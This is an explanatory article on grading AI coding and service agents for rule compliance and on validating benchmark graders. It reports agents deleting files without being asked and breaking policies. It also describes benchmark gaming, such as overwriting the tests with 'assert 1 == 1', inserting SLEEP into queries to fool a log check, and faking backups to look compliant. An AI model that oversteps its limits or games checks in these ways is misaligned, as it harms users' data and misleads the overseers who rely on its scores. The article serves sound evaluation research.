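Sometimes a team has requirements for how an agent works. It may forbid the agent to delete data, open a file of passwords or consult a source that contains the solution. If an agent repairs the median function but also wipes the project's database, the tests for the function still pass even though the run was a failure.

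Benchmarks for other kinds of agents build this into the score. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), for agents that use websites, has a measure called Completion under Policy:

```
success = 1    if the agent completed the task and broke no rule
success = 0    otherwise
```

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) applies the same condition to aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. It also reports how often the agent broke no safety rule, and how often it was safe but didn't finish. An agent that did nothing would score well on compliance alone. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, models obeyed the prohibitions in 84.8% to 95.2% of the tasks that had them, whether or not the models completed the work.

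Some breaches are visible in the final files. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares a project before and after a run to find files that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked. On file-management tasks, GPT-5 in the smolagents harness made unrequested deletions in 24% of cases. Other breaches, such as reading a private file, may leave no trace in the project. The grader needs the log to detect these, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* uses a model judge to read it. The log is also the only evidence if the agent deletes a file and later restores it.

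One of their checks is hard to justify as a general rule. It counts a run as misbehaviour if the agent skips any file on a fixed list or reads other files unnecessarily. The same agent failed this check in 41.5% of cases. Limiting what an agent reads makes sense for private data, but in ordinary code it can penalise an agent for checking how other files use a function.

A rule also has to be clear enough to grade. In *Harness-IF* (2026), each rule is narrow enough for a grader to mark it as passed, failed or not applicable from the evidence of the run. A grader could do this for "change only `stats.py`" but not for "work carefully". "Not applicable" is for conditional rules, such as updating the documentation whenever a public function changes. Without it, an agent that never changed a public function could get credit for following the rule.

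Even clear rules can produce a misleading score if there are many of them. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) added an average of about eight rules to each of 358 repository tasks. The rules covered, for example, which files to change, which tests to run and whether to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, followed 70.1% of the individual rules but met every requirement in only 19.0% of the tasks.

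Some of those failures may be due to the rules, which a language model wrote. Five engineers reviewed the rules for 50 tasks and judged 94% of the rules feasible. If the other 6% were spread at random, about 39% of the tasks would contain at least one infeasible rule, and even a perfect agent would get a strict score of about 61%.

Rules also differ in how much they matter. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, graded customer-service agents and cancelled any success that involved a violation, which removed between 27% and 78% of the successes. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking before the cancellations (68% against 61%) but a lower one afterwards (16% against 27%). Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally serious, so that failing to answer a customer's question cancels a success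 just as taking a forbidden action does.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 customer-service runs that had perfect outcome scores. One of the two types it describes was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which broke the system's rules but is much less serious than giving a refund to the wrong person.

It is therefore better to fail a run only for breaking a hard rule, meaning one the team would reject even a perfect patch for breaking. FrontierCode's blockers use the same idea. The team can report compliance with its other rules as a percentage.

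### How much of the path to prescribe

All this seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to let agents choose their own steps, so that unexpected solutions aren't punished. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid order of tools on complex tasks.

Both companies allow some checks on the process. Google suggests having a model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. In one of Anthropic's examples, a support agent must verify the customer's identity and refund no more than $100, but it can choose how to handle the rest of the conversation.

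A creative solution can be hard to tell from a breach. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the run. Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer, but the airline might have preferred the grader's verdict. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether using the loophole is acceptable, and the task should then state that decision.

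The case for grading more of the process is strongest where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that grading results alone is inadequate in fields such as medicine, finance and law. For example, an AI medical assistant could recommend a plausible treatment but invent the reasons for it, and people might not notice until a patient was harmed.

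Gritta and colleagues propose that experts write a compliance checklist for each task. A model judge reads the whole trajectory and answers yes or no to each item, with more weight given to the more important items. They tried this on 20 research questions, not on coding. One question asked how many points the drivers over 28 had scored in a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 got the right answer but added up the points without the code tool, which the checklist required it to use, and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the wrong answer.

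Failing GPT-4.1 for adding a few numbers correctly would be the kind of grading Anthropic warns against. But if the sum were a drug dose, a hospital could reasonably insist on a calculation that someone can check. The choice of grade depends largely on whether anyone can verify the result before it does harm. Tests can check the median function in a second, but they can't fully show that a change to a live database will preserve every record. It therefore makes sense to require a backup before such a change, even though many runs would succeed without one.

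A weighted checklist is a poor way to enforce that requirement. GPT-4.1 met 11 of the 12 items on its list, which is 92% if all items count equally. An agent that missed only "make a backup" would get the same score. Giving critical items more weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent can still make up for breaking a critical rule by following enough minor ones.

Agents could also learn to look compliant, for instance by making a backup that nobody could restore. Xuan and colleagues therefore favour direct tests, such as causing a real failure during the run to see whether the agent repairs it.

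### Checking the grader

Before relying on any of these grades, a team should test the grader. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, provide the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose. It covers three areas:

- Task validity: an agent should be able to succeed only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The evaluator should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, start every run from a clean environment and confirm that an automatic reference solver can complete the task.
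- Outcome validity: a pass should mean that the agent completed the task. People should check the tests, repeated runs should give the same verdict, and there should be evidence that any model judge agrees with people.
- Reporting: the results should come with known flaws, statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines for comparison.

A 2025 paper applied a checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could replace the tests with `assert 1 == 1` and score 100% without doing any of the work.

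Running an agent that does nothing takes a few minutes and exposes some grading faults. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%, because the right action in many tasks was to change nothing.

Another item on the checklist is to compare the parts of the environment that should stay the same, as well as those that should change. For code, that means checking every file in the project, including those the task doesn't mention. This catches many side effects without anyone reading a trajectory.

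Checks on logs can fail too. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, detected one kind of attack by looking for the command `SLEEP` in the database log. Agents could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it, and this inflated the benchmark's results by 32.5%. Searching a coding agent's log for the name of a testing tool could lead to the same mistake, because the name can appear in a command that failed. If a model reads the log instead, the team should report which model they used and what the model was given.

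### An invented example

Suppose a team gives an agent 100 tasks from its own repository, with one run each. These numbers are invented:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 70 |
| Passed and broke no hard rule | 64 |
| Also met the maintainer's blocking criteria | 40 |

If the team reported only the 40 patches it can merge, it would lose the information it needs to improve the agent. In 30 runs the agent didn't produce a patch that passed. In six it passed but broke a hard rule, perhaps by deleting files, and taking away its permission to delete might prevent all six. In the other 24 it passed and followed the hard rules, but the maintainer would send the patch back. Clearer instructions or one round of review might make many of those patches mergeable.

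A second agent might pass the tests in 42 runs, break no hard rules and also produce 40 patches that the maintainer would accept. Both agents score 40, but a maintainer who reviewed every passing patch would reject or discard 30 from the first agent and two from the second. The first agent solves more problems, so better instructions may help it more. The team can see this only if it reports the 70, the 64 and the 40 separately.

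The table also leaves out any breaches in the 30 runs that failed the tests. Deleting a database is just as harmful when the patch doesn't work, so the team should also report how many of the 100 runs broke a hard rule.

Reading 30 trajectories at 15 minutes each takes 7.5 hours, about one working day. Reading all 100 would take 25 hours. If the team picked its 30 at random from the 70 passing runs, it would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the six breaches, but less than a 1% chance of including all six. A sample that size can show that the agent breaks rules, but to count the breaches the team needs an automatic check of every run.

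With an automatic check in place, the team could instead spend the day reading the six flagged runs to confirm that the breaches are real, 12 of the failed runs to find out what went wrong, and 12 of the passing runs that the check cleared, in case it missed a breach.
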